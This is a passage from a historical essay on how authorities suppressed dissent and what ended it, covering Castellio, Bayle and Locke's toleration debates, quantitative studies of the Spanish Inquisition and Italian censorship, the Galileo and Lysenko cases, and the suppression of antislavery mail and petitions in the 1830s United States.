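Calvin guessed within weeks that Castellio was involved, but Geneva had no control over Basel. Castellio stayed there as a professor of Greek until he died in 1563, with new accusations of heresy pending. Suppression still kept his direct reply to Calvin's defence, written in 1554, from being printed until 1612. The reply contains his best-known sentence, that to kill a man is not to defend a doctrine but to kill a man. David Joris, an Anabaptist leader who had written to plead for Servetus's life, survived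 in Basel under a false name. The city discovered who he was three years after his death, dug up his body and burned it. Better identity checks, or a single authority over both cities, would probably have silenced both men.

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant exile in Rotterdam, generalized Castellio's argument in his *Philosophical Commentary* (1686–1688). In 1685 Louis XIV had revoked the edict that protected French Protestants, and Bayle's brother had died in a French prison. Bayle attacked the use of the biblical line that persecutors quoted most often, "compel them to come in", from one of Jesus's parables. Calvin had used it to justify punishing heretics. French bishops later used it to justify quartering soldiers on Protestant families, who were Calvin's own followers, until they converted.

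Bayle pointed out that every persecutor believes himself right. If a rule allows people who hold the true faith to use force, everyone who applies it will think it favours him. In practice, the rule permits force by anyone who is confident that his faith is true, and the stronger side wins.

Bayle thought that rival churches had no common test for deciding which of them was right. Opposing sides in a murder trial broadly agree about what counts as evidence, so his argument does not imply that murder should go unpunished, even though judges also believe themselves right. For the same reason, the argument is weaker against officials who fear a pathogen, since even hostile governments can agree on a laboratory test for one.

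Bayle held that people must obey their conscience even when it is mistaken, which seems to oblige a sincere persecutor to persecute. He saw this problem but never fully solved it.

### Can force change belief?

John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) argued that persecution would fail to save souls. A magistrate works by outward force, such as fines and prison, but true religion consists in inward belief, and nobody can believe something merely because a judge has ordered it. Persecution would therefore produce conformity and hypocrisy instead of faith.

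Locke also argued that rulers should not enforce religion even if force could change people's beliefs. If ten princes each successfully enforced a different religion and only one was true, nine populations would be trapped in error. People's salvation or damnation would then depend on where they were born.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, answered in 1690. He agreed that force cannot directly make a person believe something, but said that it may help "indirectly and at a distance". He argued that many people never examine their religion, out of laziness, habit or prejudice, and that a moderate penalty can make them consider arguments they would otherwise have ignored. A man who attends sermons to avoid a fine may be convinced by them, and his new belief will be as sincere as anyone's.

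Locke replied in two more long letters and was working on a fourth when he died in 1704. He objected that Proast's fines would fall only on dissenters, many of whom had thought hard about religion, and would spare the many people who attended the official church but had never thought about it at all. Officials could also see only whether someone conformed, not whether he had considered the arguments, so they would keep punishing him until he conformed. When Proast said that only rulers with the true religion had the right to impose these penalties, Locke answered that a ruler can rely only on his own belief about which religion is true, and that Louis XIV would reason the same way.

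These replies are strong, but they change Locke's argument from the claim that force cannot produce belief to the claim that officials cannot be trusted to use force well. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1988 that Proast had defeated the original claim. Governments can shape what people believe by banning books and choosing teachers. This works best on children, who may never learn that anyone thought differently, so an apparatus that lasted for generations would not need to convert many adults.

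### Whom Locke refused to tolerate

Locke would not tolerate atheists, because he thought promises and oaths, which hold society together, could not bind them. He also refused toleration to churches whose members owed obedience to a foreign prince, to people who taught that excommunicated kings lose their thrones or that promises to heretics need not be kept, and to those who demanded toleration for themselves but would deny it to others.

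Locke's reasons were all about security. He excluded these people because he thought they would break their word, serve an enemy or seize power, not merely because they held a false doctrine. English readers would have recognised Catholics in much of the list, and the fear had some basis. In 1570 the pope had declared Elizabeth I deposed and released her subjects from obedience, and in 1605 Catholic conspirators had tried to blow up Parliament. But the same fear made people credulous. In 1678 a swindler named Titus Oates invented a Catholic plot to kill Charles II, and English courts sent innocent men to their deaths on his evidence.

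Locke had much less evidence against atheists. He predicted how they would behave from a theory about why people keep promises. Bayle had already argued in 1682 that a society of atheists could be orderly, because people mostly act from habit, concern for their reputation and fear of the law. Denmark and Sweden, where many people do not believe in God and most say they trust strangers, suggest that Bayle was right. Locke had limited the state to protecting people's lives, liberty and property, but this limit did not protect atheists, because he wrongly believed that they threatened all three.

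### Measuring the effects of the Spanish Inquisition

Most of this debate relied on arguments and examples. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) tried to measure how persecution affects a society over centuries. They collected records of 67,521 trials by the Spanish Inquisition (1478–1834) and matched most of them to modern municipalities. For each municipality, they calculated the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident. A town with 200 years of records and trials in 20 of those years would score 0.1. They then compared these scores with census and survey data and with income today, estimated from satellite images of lights at night.

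The parts of Spain where the Inquisition persecuted more are poorer today. Median income per person was €19,450 where there were no recorded trials and below €18,000 where the Inquisition had been active in more than three years out of four. Drelichman and colleagues estimate that Spain's national output would be 4.1 per cent higher if the Inquisition had never existed. An average of 47.5 per cent of people had higher education, and having trials in half of all years, rather than none, was associated with a share 2.7 percentage points lower. People in areas with more persecution also trusted others slightly less. The Inquisition held only about 380 trials a year across Spain, but it relied on secret accusations by relatives and neighbours and announced its sentences at public ceremonies, so it could frighten many people whom it never tried.

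Inquisitors seem to have favored rich towns, so earlier poverty probably doesn't explain the association between inquisitorial activity and lower income. The Inquisition financed itself through fines and confiscations, which gave it a reason to prefer wealthy places. Its activity was five times as intense in places that had a hospital, a sign of local wealth in the early 1500s. When the researchers controlled for hospitals, the association with income shrank by a third.

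The records are incomplete, though. The database contains trials for only 44 per cent of the possible combinations of tribunal and year, and some towns that seem untouched may have lost their records. Fewer than 15 per cent of municipalities have data on trust. The researchers had no direct measure of education or trust before the Inquisition began, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish causation in a strict sense. *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition* (Vidal-Robert, 2014) had earlier linked each additional thousand trials to urbanisation rates 3 to 5 per cent lower, but it is by one of the same researchers, so it is not independent confirmation. The national estimate of 4.1 per cent is therefore best read as a rough indication.

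The study also bears on Locke's dispute with Proast. People in the more heavily persecuted places go to church more often today. Churchgoing is not the same as belief, and the association fell by about half after controlling for hospitals. Still, it is more consistent with Proast's claim that force can work indirectly than with Locke's claim that force cannot work at all.

### Did arguments or institutions end persecution?

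The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama explain the rise of toleration mainly by changes in how states governed. *Expecting the Spanish Inquisition* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) summarises Johnson and Koyama's 2019 book as arguing that religious freedom emerged only when rulers could be legitimate without being divine or heading the church. A medieval king with few officials relied on the clergy to tell his subjects to obey him, and in return he enforced the clergy's doctrine. Once states had their own tax collectors, courts and armies, they depended less on this bargain, and persecution mainly deprived them of useful subjects.

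The timing supports this explanation. Castellio's arguments were in print by 1554, but in 1632 Geneva burned Nicolas Antoine, a pastor who had come to believe in Judaism, and in 1697 Edinburgh hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy. England's Toleration Act of 1689 owed more to politics than to Locke, because the new king and queen needed the loyalty of Protestant dissenters. It did not protect Catholics or anyone who denied the Trinity, so it would not have covered Servetus.

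Strong institutions did not by themselves make rulers tolerant. Louis XIV used one of the most powerful administrations in Europe to persecute French Protestants. Arguments also shaped the form toleration took. Thomas Jefferson took notes on Locke's *Letter* in 1776, the year before he drafted Virginia's law on religious freedom, which went further than Locke by protecting people of every religion and of none.

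If Johnson and Koyama are broadly right, dissenters' arguments did less to end persecution than critics of a security apparatus tend to assume. But their account also gives a reason to worry about one. A government that based its right to rule on protecting people from catastrophe would have a motive to silence anyone who said the danger was exaggerated, because that person would also be questioning its authority.

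## Galileo, Soviet genetics and science under an enforced doctrine

Unlike Bayle's rival churches, scientists usually have a common way to settle a dispute, since they can measure a star's position or weigh a harvest. Yet authorities have enforced scientific errors for decades. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition made Galileo Galilei, the most famous astronomer in Italy, renounce the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, about which astronomers still disagreed. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics, by then a well-established science, in favour of the theories of an agronomist, Trofim Lysenko.

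### The evidence for and against a moving Earth

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed heliocentrism, the theory that the Earth spins daily and circles the Sun yearly. Galileo found new support for it with his telescope. In 1610 he reported four moons circling Jupiter, which meant that the Earth was not the centre of every orbit. He then saw Venus go through a full set of phases, as the Moon does, which was impossible in the ancient system of Ptolemy. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed a compromise, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a motionless Earth. *Teaching Galileo?* (2011) points out that Tycho's system also fitted the phases of Venus.

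If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year as the observer's position changes, an effect called stellar parallax. Galileo and his former student Benedetto Castelli looked for it in the 1610s, according to *The Accuracy of Galileo's Observations and the Early Search for Stellar Parallax*, but nobody detected it until about two centuries ago. Copernicans correctly said that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, but this answer created another difficulty.

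Stars looked like tiny discs, both to the naked eye and through early telescopes. Suppose a star looks one arcminute wide, about a thirtieth of the Moon's width, and its yearly shift is too small to notice, say less than one arcminute. Then the Earth's orbit would look smaller from the star than the star looks from the Earth. Since the distance is the same both ways, the star must be wider than the whole orbit, or more than 200 times as wide as the Sun. Tycho thought this absurd. The Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli repeated the calculation with telescopic measurements in 1651. *Galileo between Jesuits* (2021) describes his finding that even the faint star Alcor would have to rival the Earth's orbit in size.

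The discs were an optical illusion. Light spreads out slightly as it enters a telescope, so a point looks like a small disc. According to *Of Mites and Men* (2018), the first evidence of this appeared in print about ten years after Riccioli's book. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks had noticed that stars vanish instantly when the Moon passes in front of them, whereas a real disc would fade.

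Galileo's favourite argument for Copernicus's system, that the Earth's motion causes the tides, was wrong. Johannes Kepler's heliocentric tables of 1627 were better evidence, because they predicted the positions of the planets far more accurately than earlier tables. Galileo made little use of Kepler's work. An informed astronomer in 1633 could reasonably have preferred Tycho's system, but had no good reason to rule out Copernicus's.

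### From the decree of 1616 to the abjuration of 1633

The friar Niccolò Lorini, who complained to the Inquisition about Galileo in 1615, objected that heliocentrism contradicted the plain meaning of the Bible. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, a leading Church theologian, was more flexible. In a letter of April 1615, translated by Famous Trials, he approved of treating the theory as a hypothesis that fit the astronomical observations well. If anyone proved it true, he wrote, theologians would have to reconsider how they read the Bible, but he doubted that a proof existed.

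On 24 February 1616, eleven consultants to the Inquisition called heliocentrism "foolish and absurd in philosophy" and "formally heretical" (*The Inquisition's Semicolon*, 2014). "Philosophy" then included natural science, and *The Vatican and the Fallibility of Science* (2024) says that some of the people involved knew the argument against heliocentrism from the size of stars. But the public decree of 5 March gave scripture as its only reason, so the astronomical argument may have reassured the censors more than it motivated them.

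The Congregation of the Index, the cardinals in charge of prohibited books, issued that decree. They banned a book by Paolo Antonio Foscarini, a friar who had tried to reconcile Copernicus with the Bible, and all other books that taught the same doctrine. They suspended Copernicus's own book pending corrections. The English text of the *1616 Decree of the Holy Congregation for the Index against Copernicanism* gives their aim as stopping the opinion from advancing "to the prejudice of Catholic truth". Protestants had broken with Rome partly over who could interpret the Bible, and now a friar and a mathematician were reinterpreting it. The corrections to Copernicus came out in 1620, and Vatican Observatory calls them "just a few tweaks here and there".

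Bellarmine had warned Galileo in person to abandon the Copernican theory, and another official had ordered him not to hold, teach or defend it. In 1632 Galileo nevertheless published his *Dialogue*, in which three characters debate the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus. Galileo had a licence to print it, and a Roman censor had revised the preface, but Pope Urban VIII ordered the copies seized that summer.

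Inquisition officials questioned Galileo in April 1633 without telling him the charges. According to *Galileo's Three Repudiations of Copernicanism* (Kelly, 2026), they doubted they could make their case at trial, so they privately offered him leniency if he pleaded guilty. He admitted that an uninformed reader might find the Copernican arguments convincing. On 21 June they threatened him with torture, and the next day they convicted him of "vehement suspicion" of heresy. He renounced the theory and spent the rest of his life under house arrest, knowing that a second conviction could have him burned at the stake. Kelly argues that Galileo never asserted that heliocentrism was true. Most readers, then and since, have taken his *Dialogue* as an argument for it, and the judges punished him for giving that impression.

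The judges also held that an opinion "can in no wise be probable" once the Church has declared it contrary to scripture, according to the translation of the sentence at Famous Trials. This rule may have done more harm than the punishment. Bellarmine had at least allowed for the possibility of a proof, but scientists usually have to argue that a theory is probable long before anyone can prove it. Under the judges' rule, Catholics could not openly build up the evidence that might have changed the Church's position.

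### Did the condemnation damage science in Italy?

The French philosopher René Descartes lived in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power, but news of Galileo's conviction still led him to withhold *The World*, a book of physics that assumed a moving Earth. He had been working on it since 1629. In November 1633 he wrote to his friend Marin Mersenne that the news had astonished him so much that he "almost decided to burn all my papers" (quoted in Hicks, 2025, *Descartes’ reaction to Galileo’s conviction*). He had heard, wrongly, that the Inquisition had also fined Galileo. Descartes thought the cardinals were mistaken and hoped they would change their minds, but the book appeared only in 1664, after his death.

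The effect on Italian science is harder to establish. For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Blasutto and de la Croix collected data on scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications, including later editions, in modern library catalogues. The median for Italy fell from 93 in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while the median for Great Britain and Ireland rose from 77 to 137. Censored authors were more productive than the rest in the sixteenth century, but this gap later shrank, perhaps because the best writers moved to safer subjects.

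Blasutto and de la Croix then built a mathematical model of how authors learn from earlier books and choose between safe and risky subjects. They estimate that without censorship, output per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher by 1680–1749; other versions of the model give 27 to 59 per cent. They attribute about half the effect to the loss of books and half to the move towards safe subjects. Removing the fall in incomes from the model raised output by only 12 per cent.

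These percentages are easy to misread because Blasutto and de la Croix measure output on a logarithmic scale. On their figures, a typical scholar's total would have risen from about 30 publications to about 130 without censorship, which would have put Italy ahead of Britain. That is a large effect to attribute to a system that, in the model, suppressed 18 per cent of nonconformist books. The estimate also cannot isolate Galileo's case, because it covers all Catholic censorship and Italian output began to fall before his trial.

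Some historians doubt that the Church did so much damage. After 1633, Evangelista Torricelli invented the barometer in Florence and Marcello Malpighi discovered capillaries in Bologna. The historian John Heilbron showed in 1999 that churchmen had paid for a great deal of astronomy, including solar observatories inside cathedrals. War, plague and the shift of trade to the Atlantic also hurt Italy. The condemnation probably discouraged work on the structure of the universe much more than it did science in general.

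### How Lysenko defeated the geneticists

In the 1920s the Soviet Union was one of the leading countries in genetics. The botanist Nikolai Vavilov travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding. According to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*, the organisation that his former teacher William Bateson saw on a visit in 1925 had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers.

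Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, became known at the end of the 1920s for vernalisation, a technique of moistening and chilling winter wheat seeds so that farmers could sow them in spring. Botanists had known of the effect since the nineteenth century but had not found that it raised yields. Lysenko promised much bigger harvests and claimed that the treated plants passed the change on to their offspring, which geneticists already knew to be false. Experts advised thorough tests first, but the government ordered farms to adopt the technique in 1931. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) explains that geneticists offered new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko offered them in two or three. Soviet leaders, facing a food crisis, preferred his timetable. Vavilov himself helped Lysenko at first, at the request of the agriculture minister.

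By 1935 farmers were finding that vernalisation was laborious and sometimes reduced germination. Lysenko blamed enemies, and in February of that year he told a congress of farm workers that class enemies were at work in science too. Stalin called out "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!" Once officials accepted this explanation, a failed harvest no longer counted against the theory, because they could blame it on sabotage.

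Objecting to the persecution was also treated as an offence. In June 1939 Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, complained to the prime minister that Vavilov was trying to give "the impression of science being persecuted in our country". The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics.

After the war, Soviet biologists sent the Communist Party many complaints about Lysenko. But the Cold War had begun, and Stalin distrusted anyone who sided with scientists in the West. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to him that Western genetics served eugenics and racism and was useless to farmers. Stalin promised his support and personally edited the speech Lysenko gave to the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences the following summer.

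About 700 people attended that session, from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Borinskaya and colleagues record that one of them, Joseph Rapoport, predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes are, five years before the discovery of the double helix. At the end Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, so criticizing it meant criticizing the party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four more later. Rapoport refused, lost his party membership and could not return to science for about ten years.

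### How many scientists suffered, and did Lysenko cause famine?

Nobody knows how many geneticists and agronomists died in the purges, and the best figures cover particular institutions. Of the 52 members of the agricultural academy, 12 were shot on false charges between 1936 and 1938. At Vavilov's Institute of Plant Industry, Borinskaya and colleagues count at least 10 leading researchers who were shot or died in prison, 12 who survived years of prison or exile, and more than 26 who lost their jobs after his arrest. They say the list is far from complete. Lysenko denounced some of the dead himself, but Stalin's police were shooting people in every profession, so he was not responsible for every case.

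In the autumn of 1948, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. According to Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from senior posts after the session. Popular accounts often give a figure of more than 3,000 biologists "dismissed or imprisoned", without separating the two groups. Officials also destroyed textbooks and stocks of mutant organisms that geneticists had spent years breeding.

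The dates don't support the claim in some popular accounts that Lysenko's theories starved millions of Soviet citizens. The famine of 1932–33 killed about 6 million people, but he held no national office at the time and the order to use vernalisation was only a year or two old. Borinskaya and colleagues blame the forced merger of farms into collectives, the state's seizure of grain, and drought. Another 2 million or so died in the postwar famine, before the 1948 session. Hunger made officials desperate for miracles, and this helped Lysenko gain power more than his theories added to the hunger.

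Lysenko's methods still wasted land and labour, and the ban on genetics delayed better crops. The case for linking his ideas to famine is strongest in China, where the government adopted some of them, such as planting seedlings very close together, during the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62. Even there, historians generally attribute the famine more to grain seizures and the removal of workers from the fields.

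### Book licences and police power

The Church mainly controlled books. An author needed permission to print, and a reader needed permission to own a prohibited title. Between 1635 and 1641, the Inquisition refused several people permission to read the *Dialogue*, including a knight of Malta and a professor at Bologna. But people could still do science in many ways. Galileo did some of his best work on mechanics under house arrest, and astronomers could observe the sky and compare Copernicus's theory, as a hypothesis, with others.

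The Soviet state controlled books too, but it also employed almost every scientist and owned every laboratory. A geneticist who lost his post also lost his students, his instruments and the organisms he studied. This hurt genetics more than it would have hurt astronomy, because nobody can breed thousands of flies or grow acres of wheat in secret. The threat of arrest added to the pressure. One biologist recalled that people were less afraid for themselves than of incriminating friends under torture.

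Some Soviet scientists still managed to work around the doctrine. The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko had developed rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods but told the 1948 session that he had followed the official doctrine. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who was president of the USSR Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko and in return was allowed to handle the purge of the Academy's staff. The Academy lost fewer people than the universities did. Both men depended on inspectors who could not tell, or did not ask, what scientists were really doing, and closer monitoring would have exposed them.

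### Why foreign science made correction possible

A Latin translation of the *Dialogue* appeared in Protestant Strasbourg in 1635, with Galileo's secret help, and his book on mechanics came out in the Dutch city of Leiden in 1638. The ban even helped sales in Catholic France. In a letter quoted by Kelly, a relative in Lyons told Galileo that the book's printer was delighted with the ban. In England, Isaac Newton later explained why the planets move as Kepler had described, and in 1729 James Bradley announced a small yearly shift in starlight caused by the Earth's motion. The Church dropped its general ban on Copernican books in 1758 and removed the *Dialogue* from its list of prohibited books only in 1835, but Italian astronomers could learn what foreigners had found without waiting for official permission.

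A stronger Inquisition might have prevented some of this. Galileo wrote freely to friends abroad because he did not expect anyone to open his letters, though Kelly mentions one letter to him that went astray and reached the Inquisition. Officials who could read all his correspondence and close the press in Strasbourg would probably have stopped the translation.

Biologists outside the Soviet Union likewise kept genetics alive. The discovery of the double helix in 1953 made Lysenko's claims look absurd even to non-biologists. Hybrid maize offered a practical comparison. Lysenko had opposed the inbreeding it requires, but American farmers were growing it across the Midwest, and in 1955 Soviet officials bought hybrid seed from Iowa. In countries allied with the Soviet Union, East German biologists largely ignored Lysenko's doctrine, and Hungarian scientists were criticising it by 1953.

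Rivalry between states protected scientists in another way. Party officials had planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and only the military importance of nuclear research stopped them. This left physicists with influence that biologists had lost. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. He lost the presidency of the agricultural academy in 1956 but later regained it for a time. Physics institutes gave geneticists laboratories. Genetics returned fully to research and teaching only after Lysenko's last protector, Nikita Khrushchev, fell from power in October 1964, but a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s.

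Some proposals for preventing catastrophe would require a single worldwide authority, which would remove the foreign press, foreign laboratories and places of refuge, and would have no military rival to make it fear falling behind. Some pressure towards correction would remain, because wheat would still fail and domestic scientists might still complain. Stalin heard about Lysenko's failures and had begun to allow criticism of him by 1952. But by then Lysenko had survived almost 20 years of failures by making new promises, and it is hard to say how long he could have continued if nobody anywhere had been growing better crops.

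Rivalry between states also made both conflicts worse. The contest with Protestants made Rome more defensive about scripture, and the Cold War made Soviet geneticists look disloyal. A world authority with no rivals would have less reason to treat dissenters as foreign agents. That advantage would protect scientists only if the authority did not treat them as internal enemies instead, as Stalin did in the 1930s.

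### From scientific error to moral error

Science is an imperfect comparison for the moral mistakes that mainly concern critics of a security apparatus. Moral reformers have no equivalent of a telescope. A country that frees its slaves can show that people will work for wages, but it can't measure the wrongness of slavery. Scientific discoveries are also easier to recover. If the Soviet Union had burned every book on genetics in the world, someone could still have rediscovered the ratios in which peas inherit their traits by counting them again. A moral movement may depend on circumstances that do not recur, as Brown argues about abolition.

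Suppressing moral dissent is more worrying than suppressing scientific dissent. The Soviet government had strong reasons to want more food, and bad harvests gave it regular evidence that Lysenko was wrong, yet it backed him for about three decades. Officials who enforce an unjust law may never face such evidence, because other people suffer the harm. The Soviet example applies most directly where a moral error rests on a factual one, like the claim that nobody would work unless compelled.

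Both cases support leaving the losing side of a scientific dispute free to go on working. They do not show that authorities should side with dissenters, since Lysenko began as a dissenter from established genetics and the damage came when the state enforced his view. Deferring to experts would have saved Soviet genetics, but it would not have solved the problem in 1616, when many competent astronomers rejected Copernicus.

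Experts can also be right about the science and wrong about what to do with it. Lysenko's charge that genetics served eugenics was partly true. Many geneticists in the 1920s and 1930s supported sterilising people they considered unfit, and American states and Nazi Germany passed compulsory sterilisation laws. But Pope Pius XI condemned such laws in 1930, and the British Parliament rejected a bill for voluntary sterilisation in 1931. Neither decision could refute eugenics the way measurements refuted Ptolemy's astronomy. Still, a world government advised by the leading geneticists of 1930 might have made sterilisation compulsory everywhere.

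## The suppression of antislavery mail, petitions and print in the United States

The census of 1830 counted about 2 million enslaved people in the United States, nearly all of them in the South. Almost everyone now agrees that the abolitionists were right, so the censorship they faced is one of the clearest cases of authorities suppressing moral innovators. The officials who censored them said they were preventing a massacre, and they had some reason to fear one.

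### David Walker, Nat Turner and the fear of revolt

David Walker was a free black man from North Carolina who sold used clothes in Boston. In September 1829 he published his *Appeal*, a pamphlet telling enslaved people that they could rightfully kill masters who tried to keep them in bondage. Sailors carried copies to southern ports. After copies turned up in Savannah that December, Georgia's legislature quickly made it a capital crime to circulate writings that incited slaves to revolt. Louisiana and North Carolina passed similar laws in 1830.

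In August 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher in Southampton County, Virginia, led a revolt that killed about 55 white men, women and children in two days. Militias and mobs then killed dozens of black people without trial, and the state hanged Turner and nearly 20 others. Virginia's governor, John Floyd, blamed northern agitators and black preachers. Slaveholders pointed to Walker's pamphlet and to *The Liberator*, an abolitionist newspaper that William Lloyd Garrison had founded in Boston that January.

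There is no good evidence that Turner had read either. In the confession his jailers allowed a lawyer to publish, he said religious visions had inspired him. Enslaved people had also planned revolts long before an organised abolitionist press existed. But the fear was not absurd. In 1822 Charleston hanged Denmark Vesey, a free black carpenter, on a charge of plotting a revolt, and witnesses said he had cited antislavery speeches made in Congress. Those witnesses were trying to save their own lives, and some historians doubt there was a plot.

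Turner's revolt briefly widened the debate about slavery. In January 1832 Virginia's legislators, partly out of fear, openly discussed gradual emancipation, but they voted 73 to 58 against acting. Southern states then concentrated on keeping antislavery ideas out.

### The mail campaign of 1835

The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1833, rejected violence and hoped to persuade slaveholders that slavery was a sin. Arthur and Lewis Tappan, wealthy New York merchants, paid for much of its work. In the summer of 1835, the society began mailing newspapers and tracts to southern politicians, ministers and businessmen. According to Time, it sent 175,000 copies from New York in five weeks, and more than a million pieces in all. BuzzFeed News' *The Post Office Has Always Been Political* gives an estimate of 20,000 southern recipients and says that the 175,000 pieces roughly equalled the output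 of all the South's own periodicals over the same period.

The society addressed this mail to white people, but southerners worried that others would see it. Many of the tracts had pictures that people who could not read could still understand.

When a steamboat brought a large batch of antislavery tracts to Charleston, South Carolina, the postmaster, Alfred Huger, set them aside in sacks marked as suspicious. The historian Richard John told the history programme BackStory that a small group of men forced a window with a crowbar on the night of 29 July and took the sacks. He said they burned the tracts and effigies of three abolitionists the following night in front of about 2,000 people, a seventh of the city's white population.

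Huger asked Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, for instructions. The Carolinian, a North Carolina newspaper, printed Kendall's answer of 4 August. Kendall admitted that he had no legal authority to exclude newspapers because of their content, and guessed that this was because an official with such power over the press might abuse it. But he refused to order delivery. He wrote that officials had a duty to obey the law but "a higher one to the communities" where they lived, and that he would neither sanction nor condemn what Huger had done. He acknowledged that he had not seen any of the papers and was relying on Huger's description.

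The same issue of the *Carolinian* reprinted a report that an enslaved man in Washington had entered his mistress's bedroom at night with an axe. The report blamed antislavery publications because of what he had shouted. Readers in August 1835 had only this account. The man, Arthur Bowen, had been drinking and hurt nobody. His mistress asked for mercy after a court sentenced him to death, and President Andrew Jackson later pardoned him.

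Kendall told postmasters in his letter that they could hold back abolitionist mail without being punished. New York's postmaster, Samuel Gouverneur, asked the society to suspend its southern mailings and stopped forwarding them when it refused. Jackson privately suggested to Kendall that postmasters deliver the papers only to people who asked for them as subscribers, and then publish those people's names. Publishing the names would have exposed subscribers in small southern towns to mobs.

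The abolitionists saw that the reaction could help them. Elizur Wright, the society's secretary, mentioned a prosecution of New York's postmaster for withholding publications in a letter to Amos Augustus Phelps of 4 September. He also planned to print "the fury of the South in one immense gust" in the society's newspaper.

### Why Calhoun opposed Jackson's ban

In December 1835 Jackson asked Congress to ban, "under severe penalties", the mailing to southern states of publications meant to incite slaves to revolt. John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and the leading defender of slavery, opposed him. Calhoun's committee report of February 1836, reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *The Post-Office Controversy*, argues that banning circulation is the same as banning publication, and that Jackson's law would therefore violate the First Amendment. Calhoun also saw a danger to slaveholders.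 If Congress could decide which papers were incendiary, it could also decide which were not, and force southern states to admit them. A later Congress with an antislavery majority could then use the power against slavery itself.

Calhoun proposed instead to let each state decide. His bill made it a crime for a postmaster knowingly to accept mail "touching the subject of slavery" if the law of the destination state banned it. The fine was $100 to $1,000. He compared this to quarantine, since federal officials already respected state health laws that kept infected ships out of port.

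His opponents replied that nobody could separate dangerous papers from harmless ones without spying on the mail. In a reply included in Hawkins's *Federal Sedition Legislation* (2022), a collection of congressional records, John Davis of Massachusetts said that a postmaster who feared a fine would have to reject an essay on education if a state forbade anyone to educate slaves. He read out an Alabama indictment of a New York publisher for printing that God and nature forbade holding human beings in bondage. Another senator, John Niles, proposed limiting the ban to newspapers designed to cause insurrection. John Ruggles of Maine answered that this would be even harder to apply, because a postmaster could see whether a paper mentioned slavery but would have to guess what its author intended.

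In the House, Hiland Hall of Vermont wrote a minority report against any such law. He pointed out that if Congress enforced every state's list of forbidden opinions, one state could exclude Catholic doctrine and another Protestant. He also objected that a postmaster would destroy a citizen's property in secret, without a jury deciding whether the property was unlawful.

Calhoun's bill survived an early vote only because Vice-President Martin Van Buren broke an 18–18 tie in its favour. The Senate rejected it 25 to 19 on 8 June 1836. Seven senators from slave states voted against it. Even Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri, who disliked abolitionists, said he could not give some 10,000 postmasters the authority the bill proposed.

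On 2 July the U.S. Congress passed a general Post Office Act that seemed to protect the abolitionists. Any postmaster who "unlawfully" detained mail to prevent its delivery faced a fine of up to $500, up to six months in prison and a lifetime ban from the job. *Civil Liberties and the Antislavery Controversy*, a legal encyclopedia article, says that Congress apparently included this protection by accident. The act made little difference in the South. Gillman and colleagues note that it did not define an unlawful refusal, and that many later postmasters general took it to forbid delivery wherever state law banned the material. Officials therefore largely did what Calhoun wanted, even though he had lost the vote. During the Civil War the Lincoln administration used the same power over the mail against northern newspapers that opposed the war.

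### The gag rule

With the southern mail closed, the society turned to petitions, concentrating on slavery in Washington, D.C., where Congress clearly had the power to legislate. For the session that began in December 1835, a hostile House committee estimated 176 petitions with about 34,000 signatures, while Massachusetts abolitionists estimated at least 500 petitions with up to 100,000. Jenkins and Stewart (2003) say in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* that the totals grew over the next few years to thousands of petitions with hundreds of thousands of signatures.

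On 26 May 1836 the House voted 117 to 68 to set aside every petition about slavery without printing, discussing or referring it. The committee that proposed this "gag rule" said it wanted to restore "tranquility to the public mind". When the clerk called his name, John Quincy Adams, a former president who now represented Massachusetts, tried to explain that the rule was unconstitutional, but the Speaker ruled him out of order (National Archives, *Resolution by Representative John Quincy Adams holding the gag rule unconstitutional*).

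The House renewed the rule in each of the next three years. In January 1840 it voted 114 to 108 for a stricter version, under which it refused to receive the petitions at all. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress* notes that the Senate never passed a gag rule. But from March 1836 the Senate's practice was to receive such petitions and immediately reject their requests, so petitioners fared little better there.

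Adams became skilled at provoking his opponents. In February 1837 he asked whether the gag rule covered a petition that seemed to come from slaves. Southern members tried to censure him before learning that the petition's signers opposed abolition. The attempt failed, but the House resolved that slaves had no right to petition. Such quarrels put slavery back in the newspapers. The House repealed the rule on 3 December 1844, by 108 to 80.

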